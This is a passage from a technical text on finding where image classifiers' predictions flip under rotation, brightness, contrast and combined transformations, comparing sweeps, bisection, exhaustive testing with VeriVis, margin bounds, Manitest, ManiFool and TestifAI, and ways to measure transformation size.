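The first query, at 15 degrees, excluded the stretch between 7 and 8 degrees from the search. Starting from a different upper end above 21 wouldn't help. For the halfway angle to fall between 7 and 8 while low is still 0, high would have to be between 14 and 16 degrees. The prediction isn't flipped at those angles, so bisection never sets high to one of them.

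A sweep can miss the same stretch. In steps of 5 degrees, it finds no flip at 5, 10, 15 or 20 and reports 25, which is further from the true value than bisection's answer. Steps of 1 degree also miss it if the prediction is unchanged at both 7 and 8. A sweep in steps of 0.5 degrees finds the flip at 7.5, on its fifteenth query.

A sweep is sure to hit any flipped stretch wider than its spacing, but it may miss a narrower one. For example, a sweep in 5-degree steps has a one in five chance of hitting a randomly placed 1-degree stretch. Spieker and Gotlieb used 5-degree steps in the test they called exhaustive, and Engstrom and colleagues tested 31 angles spaced 2 degrees apart, so both could have missed narrow stretches.

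### How often predictions go back and forth

How much this matters depends on how often real predictions recover after a flip. In early work on very small movements, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changed its predicted label, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The paper tested convolutional networks, which many people expected to cope with shifts because they apply the same small filters at every position in an image.

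One test cropped a random square from each photograph, then shifted the crop by one pixel diagonally. For three widely used networks (VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), the label changed in 5% to 14% of cases, depending on the network and the software library that supplied it. Another test shrank each photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, which changed the label in 11% to 29% of cases. Enlarging the small picture from 100 to 101 pixels had a similar effect. When an object was moved or enlarged gradually, the score for the correct class changed unevenly, with abrupt drops between pictures that look identical to a person.

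Azulay and Weiss trace the jaggedness to the networks' design, in which many layers keep only every second position of their input to save computation. For example, a filter might respond only when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre. If the next layer keeps the even-numbered positions, it receives that response only when the eye is on an even pixel. As the dog moves sideways one pixel at a time, the response alternately disappears and returns, and the margin can rise and fall with it.

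Azulay and Weiss use a small calculation to show why blurring the responses before skipping positions removes only part of the effect. They blur a single bright point in a row of seven positions and keep every second value. This gives 0, 4, 4, 0 for one position of the point and 1, 6, 1, 0 when the point moves by one. Both rows add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the total. But networks also set low values to zero. With a cutoff of 5, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps its 6. In their tests, networks with built-in blurring still changed the label of small embedded pictures about 15% of the time.

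The rate also depended on the photograph. It was close to zero for pictures that resembled the training images, such as a centred close-up of a dog's face, and approached 30% for the least typical ones. A spacing fine enough for typical photographs may therefore be too coarse for unusual ones.

Later models make more stable predictions. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) simulated a slight turn of the camera by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. They measured how often a random shift changed the predicted label, and how often at least one of the permitted shifts did.

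| Model | Random shift, size 1 pixel | Worst shift, size 1 pixel | Random shift, size 9 pixels | Worst shift, size 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 8.4% | 30.2% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 9.5% | 34.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 14.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 4.1% | 15.8% |

DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled pictures, changed its label less than half as often as ResNet50. OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned pictures, did no better than ResNet50, so a large training set doesn't guarantee stability. (The abstract gives a much higher figure, about 40% of test images after a one-pixel shift. It refers to a stricter test, in which the model picks the most similar photograph from a set of 1,300 and the pick has to stay the same.)

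These rates show that labels depend on the exact position of the frame, but not how many labels change and then change back. Finding that out requires following one image along one parameter. Shifman and Weiss did this with a photograph of a golf ball and found that DINOv2's score for "golf ball" still changed drastically within a few pixels. Pei and colleagues followed MobileNet, a small classifier for phones, along two transformations. When they smoothed a picture, every smoothing window above a certain size flipped the prediction, as bisection requires. When they changed the brightness, values that flipped the prediction alternated with values that didn't, in no obvious pattern. They report that most of their twelve transformations behaved like brightness.

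Rotation seems to belong with brightness. The separate stretches of errors that Engstrom and colleagues plotted came from rotated photographs, and *Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (Barbany Mayor, 2020) plots a similarly uneven pattern for handwritten digits under combined rotations and shifts. The premise isn't safe even for blur, since some of the medical answers that Hao and Floresca tested recovered as the blur increased.

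Redesigning a model can make its predictions more consistent when an image shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes an image model redesigned for this purpose. It was more robust than the other models tested, both to movements measured in sixths of a pixel and to shifts of the frame.

Shifman and Weiss instead change the model's input and leave the model itself unchanged. Their method scores every possible crop of a picture with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the model. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the model receives the same pixels. With this method, the share of DINOv2's labels that some one-pixel shift could change fell from 6.6% to 1.3%, and its accuracy fell by about 1.5 percentage points.

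### Testing every distinct image

A finer sweep narrows the gaps between samples but doesn't remove them. Pei and colleagues removed them for software that copies whole pixels, where angles very close together give the same image. Their tool, VeriVis, tests every distinct image in the range.

The angles it tests are called critical parameter values. They form an increasing list c₁, c₂, …, cₙ with one property: for any value c between two neighbours on the list, the transformed image is identical to the image at one of those neighbours. Testing the whole list is therefore as good as testing every angle in the range. VeriVis works as follows:

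1. For each pixel, find every place in the grid that it can reach within the chosen range.
2. For each of these places, calculate a parameter value that puts the pixel there.
3. Do the same for every new colour value that the transformation can give the pixel. (Rotation gives none, but brightness and contrast do.)
4. Combine all the values, remove duplicates and sort them.
5. Transform the image at each value on the list, run the model and compare the label with the reference prediction.

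A pixel on the middle row of a 299 × 299 image, 140 columns from the centre, moves up or down by 140 sin φ rows when the image is rotated by φ. Rounding sends it to the next row when this distance passes 0.5, at 0.20 degrees, and it changes rows again at about 0.61, 1.02, 1.43 and 1.84 degrees. A pixel on the same row but 10 columns from the centre moves by about a third of a row at 2 degrees, so rounding leaves it in place. The outermost pixels move first, at about 0.19 degrees, and any smaller rotation leaves the image unchanged.

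The combined list for all pixels is long. The introduction to Pei and colleagues' paper gives the figure quoted earlier, 95,496 angles between −2 and 2 degrees for a 299 × 299 image, but their results table gives that number for 224 × 224 images and 225,552 for 299 × 299. The table is almost certainly right. Pixels a quarter-turn apart change place at the same angles, so the number of angles can be estimated by adding up the row and column changes of all pixels and dividing by four. This gives roughly 98,000 for the smaller size and 233,000 for the larger, close to the table's figures.

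The list has 225,552 angles, so a sweep in steps of 0.01 degrees would skip more than 500 distinct images between queries. Most neighbours on the list differ in only a few pixels, so a flip in just one of the skipped images is unlikely, but a sweep can't rule it out.

The lists for other transformations vary in length. There are 200 entries for brightness changes of up to 100 levels either way, and 32,512 for multiplying contrast by a factor from 0.5 to 2. Scaling a 299 × 299 image by up to 1% has 788,544 entries, because the software may stretch the width and height by different amounts.

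Pei and colleagues ran VeriVis on six ImageNet classifiers, four models that steer cars and five commercial image-recognition services, and found flips or comparable failures in all of them. Within 2 degrees of rotation, VGG-16 flipped on an average of 8,783 distinct images per photograph (9% of the images on its list) and Inception-v3 on 45,643 (20%). Each average comes from only ten photographs, so a few fragile ones could account for much of it. For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a search guided by the model's gradients.

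The abstract also reports that VeriVis verified about 31.7% of test images, meaning that it tested every distinct version and found no flip. This figure is an average over four simple transformations tested on one network, MobileNet. The transformations are thickening bright areas, thinning them, smoothing, and mirroring, and none has more than four distinct versions per image. The share of photographs whose prediction stays the same under all 95,496 rotations is probably much lower, since Pei and colleagues report that the share of verified images fell as the number of distinct versions grew.

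Time limits the range that VeriVis can cover. On a 2017 laptop, checking one photograph took 5 seconds for brightness and about 12 minutes for 2 degrees of rotation with VGG-19. Covering 30 degrees in each direction would take about 15 times as long, or about three hours per photograph.

The choice of interpolation further limits exhaustive testing. The count of rotations assumes nearest-pixel interpolation. With bilinear interpolation, a pixel whose sampling point moves from a neighbour of value 50 to one of value 200 takes on all the values in between. If the software rounds the result to whole numbers, the list of distinct images is still finite but many times longer. If it passes unrounded numbers to the network, almost every angle gives a slightly different image, and there are too many to test.

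### Stepping by a bound on the margin

Another way to close the gaps uses the size of the margin instead of only its sign. Suppose the tester knows a number L such that the margin never changes by more than L per degree:

|margin at a − margin at b| ≤ L × |a − b|, for all angles a and b in the range

If the margin at some angle is m, it can't fall below zero within m/L degrees of that angle. With a margin of 4 and an L of 2 per degree, no flip is possible within 2 degrees on either side. (Margins of this size come from a network's raw scores, which can be any number, before the final step converts them to values between 0 and 1.)

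The tester can then move forward by exactly the distance that the last query has cleared:

| Angle | Margin | Cleared distance (L = 2) | Next angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 4.8 |

The steps get shorter as the margin shrinks and longer as it recovers, and they can't jump over the first flip, even a very narrow one. The margin has to reach zero before the prediction flips, so d degrees before that point it is at most L × d, and the next step is at most d. In the earlier example, this method would slow down before 7 degrees, no matter how much the margin recovers between 8 and 21. Because the steps approach the crossing without passing it, the tester needs to set a minimum step, say 0.01 degrees, and when the steps get that small, stop and check directly for a flip.

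The same bound can rule out flips between the angles tested in a completed sweep. If two neighbouring angles are s degrees apart and neither prediction has flipped, there is no flip between them as long as their margins add up to more than L × s. At a spacing of 0.5 degrees and an L of 2, the sum has to exceed 1. The tester needs more queries only in the gaps that fail this check.

It is hard to find an L that is both correct and small enough to be useful. Estimating L from the steepest slope of the margin between neighbouring sampled angles can fail, because a narrow dip between two samples doesn't show up in those slopes either. In the example with flips between 7 and 8 degrees, the margins at 5 and 10 degrees could be nearly equal, which would suggest a small L where a large one is needed.

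Calculating L from the network's weights avoids this problem but usually gives an enormous number. The simplest calculation multiplies together the most that each layer can magnify a difference. If each of 20 layers can at most double a difference, the product is about a million. All 20 layers would hardly ever reach their maximum on the same image, but the bound has to allow for it. The number of queries rises with L. If the margin stays around 4, covering 30 degrees takes about 15 queries with an L of 2, about 1,500 with an L of 200, and millions with an L of a million. Much of the work on methods for proving that a whole interval contains no flips goes into tightening the bounds.

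A real model's margin can also change sharply over a small change in the parameter. In Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel tests on black backgrounds, the top class's score moved by 3 to 9 percentage points on average, and by far more in their jagged examples. In a 299-pixel image, pixels near the edge move by one pixel for every 0.4 degrees of rotation, so the margin can jump many times during a 10-degree turn.

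With nearest-pixel interpolation, no L exists. The image stays the same between two critical angles and then changes suddenly, so the margin jumps at a single angle, and no limit on its change per degree can cover that jump. Stepping by a margin bound therefore suits smooth interpolation such as bilinear. VeriVis, however, needs the rounding that causes the image to jump.

### Line searches in working code

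Foolbox, a Python package for finding changes that fool image models, includes both basic searches, the sweep and the bisection, for contrast reduction. By default, LinearSearchContrastReductionAttack sweeps in 1,000 steps and BinarySearchContrastReductionAttack bisects in 15.

Baidu's *contrast reduction* (2019), a short piece of source code from the company's own robustness benchmark, shows the formula for such a sweep. Each pixel value p becomes

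(1 − ε) × p + ε × g

where g is the grey halfway between black and white, and ε runs from 0 (the original) to 1 (a plain grey rectangle). At ε = 0.2, a dark pixel of 50 becomes 65.5 and a light one of 200 becomes 185.5. The difference between them shrinks from 150 to 120. Multiplying every pixel by 0.8 would shrink it by the same amount, but would also darken the whole picture. The code tries ε = 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and so on, and by default stops at the first value that changes the label. Foolbox blends towards the same grey unless the user chooses another.

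Bisection is convenient for loss of contrast because the prediction has nearly always flipped at the upper end. At ε = 1 every photograph becomes the same grey rectangle, so the model gives them all the same label, and the prediction has flipped for every photograph that didn't already have that label. Rotation has no end point at which all photographs become identical.

The 15 bisection steps narrow ε to about 0.00003, more than 30 times finer than the sweep's 0.001, with a small fraction of the queries. According to Foolbox's documentation, both attacks are meant to find the smallest change that fools the model. Bisection finds it only if the prediction stays flipped as the contrast falls further. If the sweep gives a smaller ε for the same image, the prediction recovered somewhere between the two values. Running both attacks on a few hundred images takes little compute and tests whether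 predictions stay flipped.

Baidu's Perceptron benchmark has ready-made sweeps for rotation and brightness. According to Perceptron's *Safety Metrics*, they test 1,000 values by default and stop when the model misclassifies the image. The "verify" option returns a provable bound instead of testing sampled values. To find the flip threshold, a tester needs to supply the model's own reference prediction as the label, because otherwise the sweep stops at the first wrong answer.

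### A practical procedure

For most models and transformations, a tester has neither a short list of distinct images nor a usable L. A combination of sweeps and bisection is then the best available method. In the example with flips between 7 and 8 degrees and above 21, it goes like this:

1. **Coarse sweep.** Test 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 degrees. The first flip found is at 25, after 5 queries.
2. **Finer sweep below that flip.** Test every 0.5 degrees from 0 upwards, skipping angles already tested. The first flip is now at 7.5, after 14 more queries.
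3. **Bisection last.** Narrow the interval between 7 and 7.5 degrees. Six more queries reduce it to between 7.00 and 7.01.

The search in this direction takes 25 queries in total. A sweep in steps of 0.01 degrees would have needed about 700 to reach the same flip. If the coarse sweep finds no flip, the finer sweep has to cover the whole range, which takes 60 queries for 30 degrees. The tester then repeats the procedure in the other direction, where the finer sweep can stop at 7 degrees because a flip at a larger angle wouldn't change φ*.

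The coarse sweep only saves work. It gives the finer sweep an upper limit, which may be as low as 5 degrees for fragile photographs. The finer sweep determines which flips the search can miss, so any spare queries should go to that sweep rather than to more bisection steps.

A report should give both the precision of the bisection and the step size of the sweep. In the example, bisection located the crossing to within 0.01 degrees, but the sweep tested smaller angles only every 0.5 degrees. An accurate report would be "first flip found at 7.01 degrees, after a sweep in steps of 0.5 degrees". Writing only "φ* = 7.01" would suggest that the search had ruled out every smaller angle, but it could have missed a flipped interval 0.3 degrees wide between 3 and 3.5 degrees.

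To choose the spacing, the tester can take a random sample of the photographs, halve the spacing and count how many thresholds fall. If 20 out of 200 fall when the spacing goes from 0.5 to 0.25 degrees, the original spacing was too coarse for at least a tenth of the sample. If none fall, narrower stretches may still exist, but they are probably rare at that scale. The sample should include unusual photographs as well as typical ones, because Azulay and Weiss saw labels change much more often on pictures unlike the training images.

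## Measuring and comparing the size of a transformation

Suppose a search finds that a model's prediction for a photograph flips after 14 degrees of rotation or 40 levels of added brightness. We need a common unit to say which change is smaller. Combined changes raise the same problem, because a 5-degree rotation with 20 levels of added brightness is neither clearly larger nor clearly smaller than a 10-degree rotation alone.

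### Parameter values and shares of a range

The raw parameter value is often the most useful number. An engineer who knows that a camera mount can slip by 3 degrees needs thresholds in degrees. But the same value can affect two images very differently. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) points out that brightening a picture makes its objects easier to see if the picture is dark, but harder to see if it is already bright. An average brightness threshold of 40 levels would mix the two cases.

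Dividing each value by the largest one allowed removes the units. In MetaVLM, the search tool for underwater images, Yousaf and colleagues divide each parameter's distance from its neutral value by the largest permitted distance, then add the results. The limits include 5 degrees for rotation, 0.3 for zoom and 3% for a sideways shift, so a 3-degree rotation with a 2% shift has a size of 3/5 + 2/3, or about 1.27. Isaku and colleagues similarly multiply the share of the picture that their coloured patch affects by its strength, as a fraction of the 48 levels allowed. A patch that covers 2% of the picture with a strength of 24 has a size of 0.02 × 0.5, or 0.01.

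These sizes depend on limits that the tester chose. If MetaVLM allowed 10 degrees of rotation, a 3-degree turn would count half as much, although the picture would be the same. The limits may also be far from equal in how visible they are. Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations*, measured how far they had to alter a photograph before people could pick out the altered version three times out of four. It took a rotation of about 3.6 degrees or an enlargement of about 3%. On MetaVLM's scale, that rotation has a size of 0.72 and that enlargement a size of 0.10, so two equally noticeable changes differ by a factor of seven. (People go on recognising objects under much larger changes than the ones they can just detect.)

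### Pixel distance and image-quality scores

Pixel distance needs no limits and applies to any change, but it ignores where the changes occur and what they mean. Pictures that look alike can be far apart, like the shifted stripes described earlier, and Barbany Mayor found large distances even after small shifts of a handwritten digit. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the pixel distance is small.

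Image-quality scores are meant to be closer to human judgement, but the most common one is pixel distance on another scale. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

where MSE is the average squared difference between the two images' pixel values. A higher PSNR means a closer match. If every pixel is off by 25.5 levels, the PSNR is 20 decibels (dB).

In *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing*, Mzoughi, Elshafei and Khomh (2025) test models that divide street scenes into regions such as road and car, and they reject any transformed image with a PSNR below 20 dB. They chose PSNR over SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure, because PSNR is quicker to compute and already has an established cutoff.

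A minimum PSNR can reject nearly identical pictures when the change is geometric. *Sharp Monocular View Synthesis in Less Than a Second* (2025), a study of software that generates new views of a scene, shifted a photograph by 1%, which people can barely see. The shifted photograph had a PSNR of 11.2 dB, almost the same as the 10.7 dB of an unrecognisable "mean image". Their SSIM scores were also close, at 0.375 and 0.351. A tester who required at least 20 dB would discard the shifted photograph without checking whether it flips the prediction.

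Scores based on neural networks do better in this case. DISTS, which compares the features that a network extracts from two images, gave a distance of 0.079 for the shifted photograph and 0.859 for the mean image. But these scores also fail in some cases. In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022), viewers judged which of two pictures was closer to a reference. A one-pixel shift did not change their answers, but it often changed which picture was closer according to LPIPS, another network-based score.

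Alabau-Bosque and colleagues compared six measures, including SSIM, LPIPS, DISTS and plain pixel distance, with human vision. They worked out what distance on each measure corresponds to a barely noticeable distortion. On ImageNet photographs, all six reached that distance at rotations between 0.11 and 0.22 degrees, whereas people barely notice a rotation of 3.6 degrees. DISTS was among the closest to human vision on shifts but the furthest from it on rotation.

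Hu and colleagues measure changes such as brightness, contrast, blur and noise on a scale from 0 to 1, using VIF, a score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. The size of a change is 1 − VIF, or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, as brightening a dark photograph can. VIF suits only changes that weaken the image locally or add noise to it, so the scale can be used to compare a brightness threshold with a blur threshold, but not with a rotation threshold.

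### Length along a path of transformed images

Pixel distance also stops growing once an object has moved clear of its old position. Suppose a white square 4 pixels wide sits on a black background, with white as 1 and black as 0. Moving the square sideways by 4 pixels changes 32 pixels, and so does moving it by 20, so the ℓ2 distance from the original is √32 in both cases.

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, solve this by adding up many small distances along the way. Each one-pixel move of the square changes 8 pixels, a distance of √8, or 2.83. Here are both measures, divided by the norm of the picture:

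| Shift | Direct pixel distance | Sum of one-pixel steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 2 pixels | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 4 pixels | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 20 pixels | 1.41 | 14.14 |

Every possible picture is a point in a space with one coordinate per pixel. The rotated versions of a photograph lie on a curve in that space. Varying the scale as well gives a curved surface, called a manifold. The direct pixel distance is measured along a straight line that cuts through the space between two points on the surface, like a tunnel between two cities. Fawzi and Frossard instead use the length of the shortest path that stays on the surface, known as the geodesic distance.

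For a single parameter, such as rotation by a positive angle φ, the size is

size(φ) = (1 / ‖I‖) × ∫₀^φ ‖∂I_θ/∂θ‖ dθ

The size of a rotation by φ is (1/‖I‖) ∫₀^φ ‖∂I_θ/∂θ‖ dθ, where I is the original image and I_θ is the image rotated by θ. The derivative ∂I_θ/∂θ is the rate at which each pixel's value changes as the image turns, and its ℓ2 norm combines those rates into one number. The integral adds up that number from 0 to φ. Dividing by ‖I‖ keeps the size the same if every pixel value is doubled. A tester can estimate the size by rotating the image in steps of 0.1 degrees, adding up the ℓ2 distances between consecutive images and dividing the total by ‖I‖.

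If rotation pushes nothing out of the frame, each further degree changes the picture by the same amount, so the size of the rotation is its angle multiplied by a constant that depends on the image. The constant is high for a photograph of dense leaves, where a small turn changes most pixels, and low for a photograph of fog.

### When length and degrees give different answers

For one image rotated in one direction, ordering the rotations by angle or by length gives the same result. The length is the integral of a norm, which is never negative, so it can't decrease as the angle φ grows. Among rotations that flip the prediction, the one with the smallest angle therefore also has the smallest length.

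When two changes go in opposite directions, the one with the larger parameter value can follow the shorter path through pixel space. For example, adding 60 brightness levels to a snow scene may give a shorter path than subtracting 40, because brightening clips most of the pixels at the maximum value.

Averages over images can change as well. Suppose two photographs flip at 10 degrees. Photograph A changes by 0.02 per degree, and photograph B changes five times as much, by 0.10. Their thresholds are equal in degrees, but their sizes are 0.2 and 1.0. A second model flips A at 20 degrees and B at 5:

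| | Photograph A | Photograph B | Average angle | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10 degrees (0.2) | 10 degrees (1.0) | 10 | 0.60 |
| Second model | 20 degrees (0.4) | 5 degrees (0.5) | 12.5 | 0.45 |

The second model is more robust when measured in degrees but less robust when measured by length, because the average length gives more weight to the result for B.

Fawzi and Frossard measured only geometric changes, but the same formula works for brightness. Without clipping, adding b levels to every pixel has a size of b divided by the root-mean-square pixel value. If that value is 130 for both photographs, adding 40 levels has a size of 0.31. The 14-degree rotation from the start of this section has a size of 0.28 for photograph A and 1.4 for photograph B, so it is a smaller change than the brightening for A and a larger one for B.

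Whether this is an improvement depends on what the tester wants to know. Length measures the total change in the pixels, but a person looking at the leaves and the fog would say that both are tilted by the same angle.

Dividing by the norm also makes the measured size depend on how bright the image is. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, shows white strokes on black. If the colours are inverted, rotating a digit changes the pixels by just as much as before, provided the software fills the corners with white. But the norm of a typical image becomes almost three times as large, so every measured size shrinks to about a third.

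The measured path length also depends on the interpolation. With nearest-pixel interpolation, pixels jump at slightly different angles, so measuring in smaller steps gives a longer path for the same rotation. For example, if 100 pixels change by one level at the same moment, the ℓ2 distance is 10, but if they change one after another, the steps add up to 100. Smooth interpolation avoids this problem.

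### The Manitest search and its results

Manitest looks for the flip with the shortest path, using a method called fast marching. With two parameters, such as rotation and scale, the search goes like this:

1. Lay a grid over the parameter values. Give the untransformed image a distance of zero and every other grid point a distance of infinity.
2. Pick the point with the smallest distance among those not yet settled, and settle it.
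3. Run the classifier on the image at that point. If the label differs from the reference prediction, stop. The point's distance divided by ‖I‖ is the score.
4. Otherwise, update the distances of the neighbouring points, and return to step 2.

The search spreads outwards from the original image and reaches grid points in order of distance, so the first point that flips the prediction is the nearest one on the grid that does. Its paths can run diagonally between grid points, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm doesn't allow. With one parameter, the search simply sweeps in both directions at once.

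Like any sweep, Manitest tests only the transformations on its grid, so it can miss the smallest one that flips a prediction. Its rotation grid is coarse. Fawzi and Frossard used steps of half a pixel for shifts, 0.1 for scale and π/20 radians (9 degrees) for rotation, so the first two pure rotations tested are 9 and 18 degrees. If an image's prediction first flips at 10 degrees, the image would get the score for 18 degrees, or for some combination with a shift or a change of scale that the search reached earlier.

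Four classifiers were tested on MNIST. Two were support vector machines, an older type of classifier. The linear one separates classes with a flat boundary, and the RBF one uses a curved boundary. The other two were a small convolutional network and a classifier built on scattering, a set of fixed filters designed to tolerate small deformations. A higher score means the image has to change more before the predicted label changes.

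| Classifier | Test error | Shifts | Scale and rotation | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 8.4% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| RBF SVM | 1.4% | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Convolutional network | 0.7% | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Scattering | 0.8% | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

The last two classifiers have almost the same error, but the scattering classifier tolerates clearly larger shifts, while the network scores slightly higher on scale and rotation. Accuracy on untransformed images would not have revealed either difference. Every classifier scores lowest when all three changes are allowed, because extra parameters can reduce the size of the smallest transformation that flips the prediction but never increase it.

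When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly shifted, scaled and rotated digits to the training set, the RBF machine's score for all three changes rose by around 50%. This made it higher than the convolutional network's score, though that network had trained without the added digits.

On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks with one, two and three hidden layers had test errors of 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. Their invariance scores, given only as a plot, rose with every added layer. The third layer lowered the error by just 2.3 points but raised the invariance score strongly. These networks were weak even for 2015, so we can infer little about current models from their scores, but the results again show that accuracy and robustness are different properties.

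Scores were generally much lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and Fawzi and Frossard conclude that robustness is harder to achieve on natural images. The altered picture was hard to tell from the original when the score was average or below, which supports their conclusion. However, the normalisation may account for part of the gap, because photographs have far fewer black pixels than MNIST digits and therefore larger norms.

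### ManiFool: following the gradient

The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which makes Manitest slow for large networks. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with a search called ManiFool that moves step by step towards a flip:

1. Choose a rival class. Calculate how each pixel affects the gap between the reference class's score and the rival's. These effects form the gradient.
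2. Find the small combination of turning, shifting and scaling that comes closest to the pixel changes that would shrink the gap fastest.
3. Apply a step of that combination, with a step length that reduces the gap as much as possible. Add part of the previous step, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.
4. Run the classifier. If the label is unchanged, repeat from step 1 with the new image.
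5. Once the label changes, combine all the steps into one transformation and estimate its path length.
6. Do the same for the other most likely classes, and keep the shortest result.

The second step restricts the search to transformed images, because following the gradient alone would change scattered pixels in ways that no rotation or shift can.

To estimate the length, Kanbak and colleagues apply the final transformation gradually, increasing all its parameters together, and add up the pixel distances between stages. A different route might be shorter, so the estimate can be too high. The search can also end at a flip that isn't the nearest one, because it follows the slope of the score instead of exploring in all directions.

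The comparison used 1,000 MNIST images and a small convolutional network, with the same length estimate for both methods. The times are averages per image on a server without a graphics card.

| Transformations | ManiFool score | ManiFool time | Manitest score | Manitest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts | 1.68 | 2.6 s | 1.54 | 2.7 s |
| Shifts and rotation | 1.40 | 3.6 s | 1.33 | 23.9 s |
| Shifts and scale | 1.41 | 6.2 s | 1.32 | 34.6 s |
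| All three | 1.26 | 3.1 s | 1.25 | 29.5 s |

Both methods search for the smallest change that flips the label, so lower scores are better. ManiFool's scores were 1% to 9% higher than Manitest's. ManiFool had no real speed advantage with shifts alone, which need two parameters, but it was about six to ten times faster with three or four parameters. Manitest's scores are exact only for its grid, so the true minimum may be lower than both methods' scores.

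Kanbak and colleagues then ran ManiFool on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, using AlexNet and several versions of VGG and ResNet, the standard image networks of the time. They also applied random transformations of a fixed path length and recorded how often the predicted label changed. This is a violation rate for a given length instead of a given angle. Their random-case score is the smallest length at which at least half of the random transformations flip the label.

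Within each family, deeper networks scored higher on both measures. But ResNet-18 was less robust than the shallower VGG-16, so depth didn't explain all the differences. The worst-case and random-case scores were correlated, but they ranked the networks differently. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 did better relative to the VGG networks on random transformations than on worst-case ones. A tester therefore has to decide whether to focus on typical transformations or on the most harmful one, which is the one an attacker who combines rotation with shifts looks for.

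The images that ManiFool finds are also useful for training. Kanbak and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and continued its training on different sets of images. After one extra pass through the data, the average worst-case scores were:

| Extra training images | Score |
|---|---|
| None (original network) | 1.13 |
| Untransformed | 1.10 |
| Randomly transformed | 1.55 |
| Transformed by ManiFool | 1.78 |

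The random transformations were as long as the median ManiFool transformation, so the extra gain came from choosing harmful changes rather than larger ones. The network also improved on random transformations, which suggests that it hadn't just become harder to fool with ManiFool, the search used to measure the result. At a path length of 2.5, the rate at which random transformations changed its labels fell by more than 20%. Its accuracy on ordinary test images dropped by 0.6%.

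### Several transformations at once

With one parameter, the boundary for an image is a point on a line. With two, it is usually a curve, and with three, a surface. For example, the prediction for a photograph might flip at a rotation of 14 degrees, a brightness change of 40 levels, or a combination of 8 degrees and 20 levels. Finding the smallest change requires measuring all the parameters in a common unit, and the choice of unit can affect which point on the boundary is nearest to the original image.

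Mapping the whole surface is expensive. Three transformations with six severity levels each, from 0 (no change) to 5, give 6³ = 216 combinations. With 10,000 test images, that means 2.16 million runs of the model. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, test the simple combinations and predict the rest. The 216 combinations break down as follows:

| Transformations applied | Combinations | What TestifAI does |
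|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Runs the model |
| One | 15 | Runs the model |
| Two | 75 | Runs the model |
| Three | 125 | Predicts the accuracy |

If the transformations acted independently, multiplication would be enough. Suppose the model is right on 90% of images after one change, 80% after another and 70% after a third. The prediction for all three together is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. (This slightly overstates the damage, because it counts images that the model gets wrong from the start more than once.)

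Real-world image changes interact, so a lane detector may cope with fog or motion blur alone but fail when both are present. TestifAI therefore trains a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results for single changes and pairs. The forest learns how severity levels combine and estimates the vision model's accuracy when three changes are applied together.

Arif and colleagues checked the predictions against full test results for four vision models and one language model. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the true accuracy. The hardest region has all three changes at level 3 or above, so the forest's training data included none of its combinations. Even there, the error in average accuracy was at most 10.9 points.

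Skipping the 125 triple combinations cuts the number of model runs by 58%. TestifAI can also stop a test early, once the accuracy has settled over several batches of 100 images, which raised the total reduction to between 62% and 83% on the four vision tasks. Testing only single changes and pairs cuts a larger share of the runs when there is a fourth transformation, because they then make up only 170 of 1,296 combinations, or 13%.

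The method fails if three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals. Arif and colleagues found that testing a modest number of triple combinations improves the predictions, but TestifAI can't yet detect automatically when these combinations are needed.

TestifAI estimates the share of images that the model labels correctly at each combination of severity levels. A tester can use these estimates to find where accuracy drops below, say, 90%, which gives an approximate boundary for the test set. The estimates don't show where the prediction for any single image flips, and they can't locate a boundary more precisely than the gap between two severity levels.

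Severity levels also measure size as a share of a range, and have the same drawback. Arif and colleagues compared two altered versions of one image whose levels both added up to 10. One combined four changes at levels 1, 1, 3 and 5, and still looked like a plausible input. The other combined three changes, and they judged it probably invalid. An image-quality score based on network features gave these two versions different values, 0.043 and 0.088. But for other images, it gave equal scores to a picture people could identify and one they couldn't.

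## When a changed prediction is an error

If a classifier labels a photograph "dog" and then labels it "fox" after a 14-degree turn, most people would call the new label an error. Assuming the original label was correct, that judgement rests on three premises:

1. The correct label is still "dog" at 14 degrees.
2. The turned photograph still shows enough to recognise the dog.
3. The model's task includes photographs tilted this far.

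A flip is an error that a better model would have avoided if the new label is wrong, a viewer could still read the picture, and the model could receive such a picture in use.

### Four difficult cases

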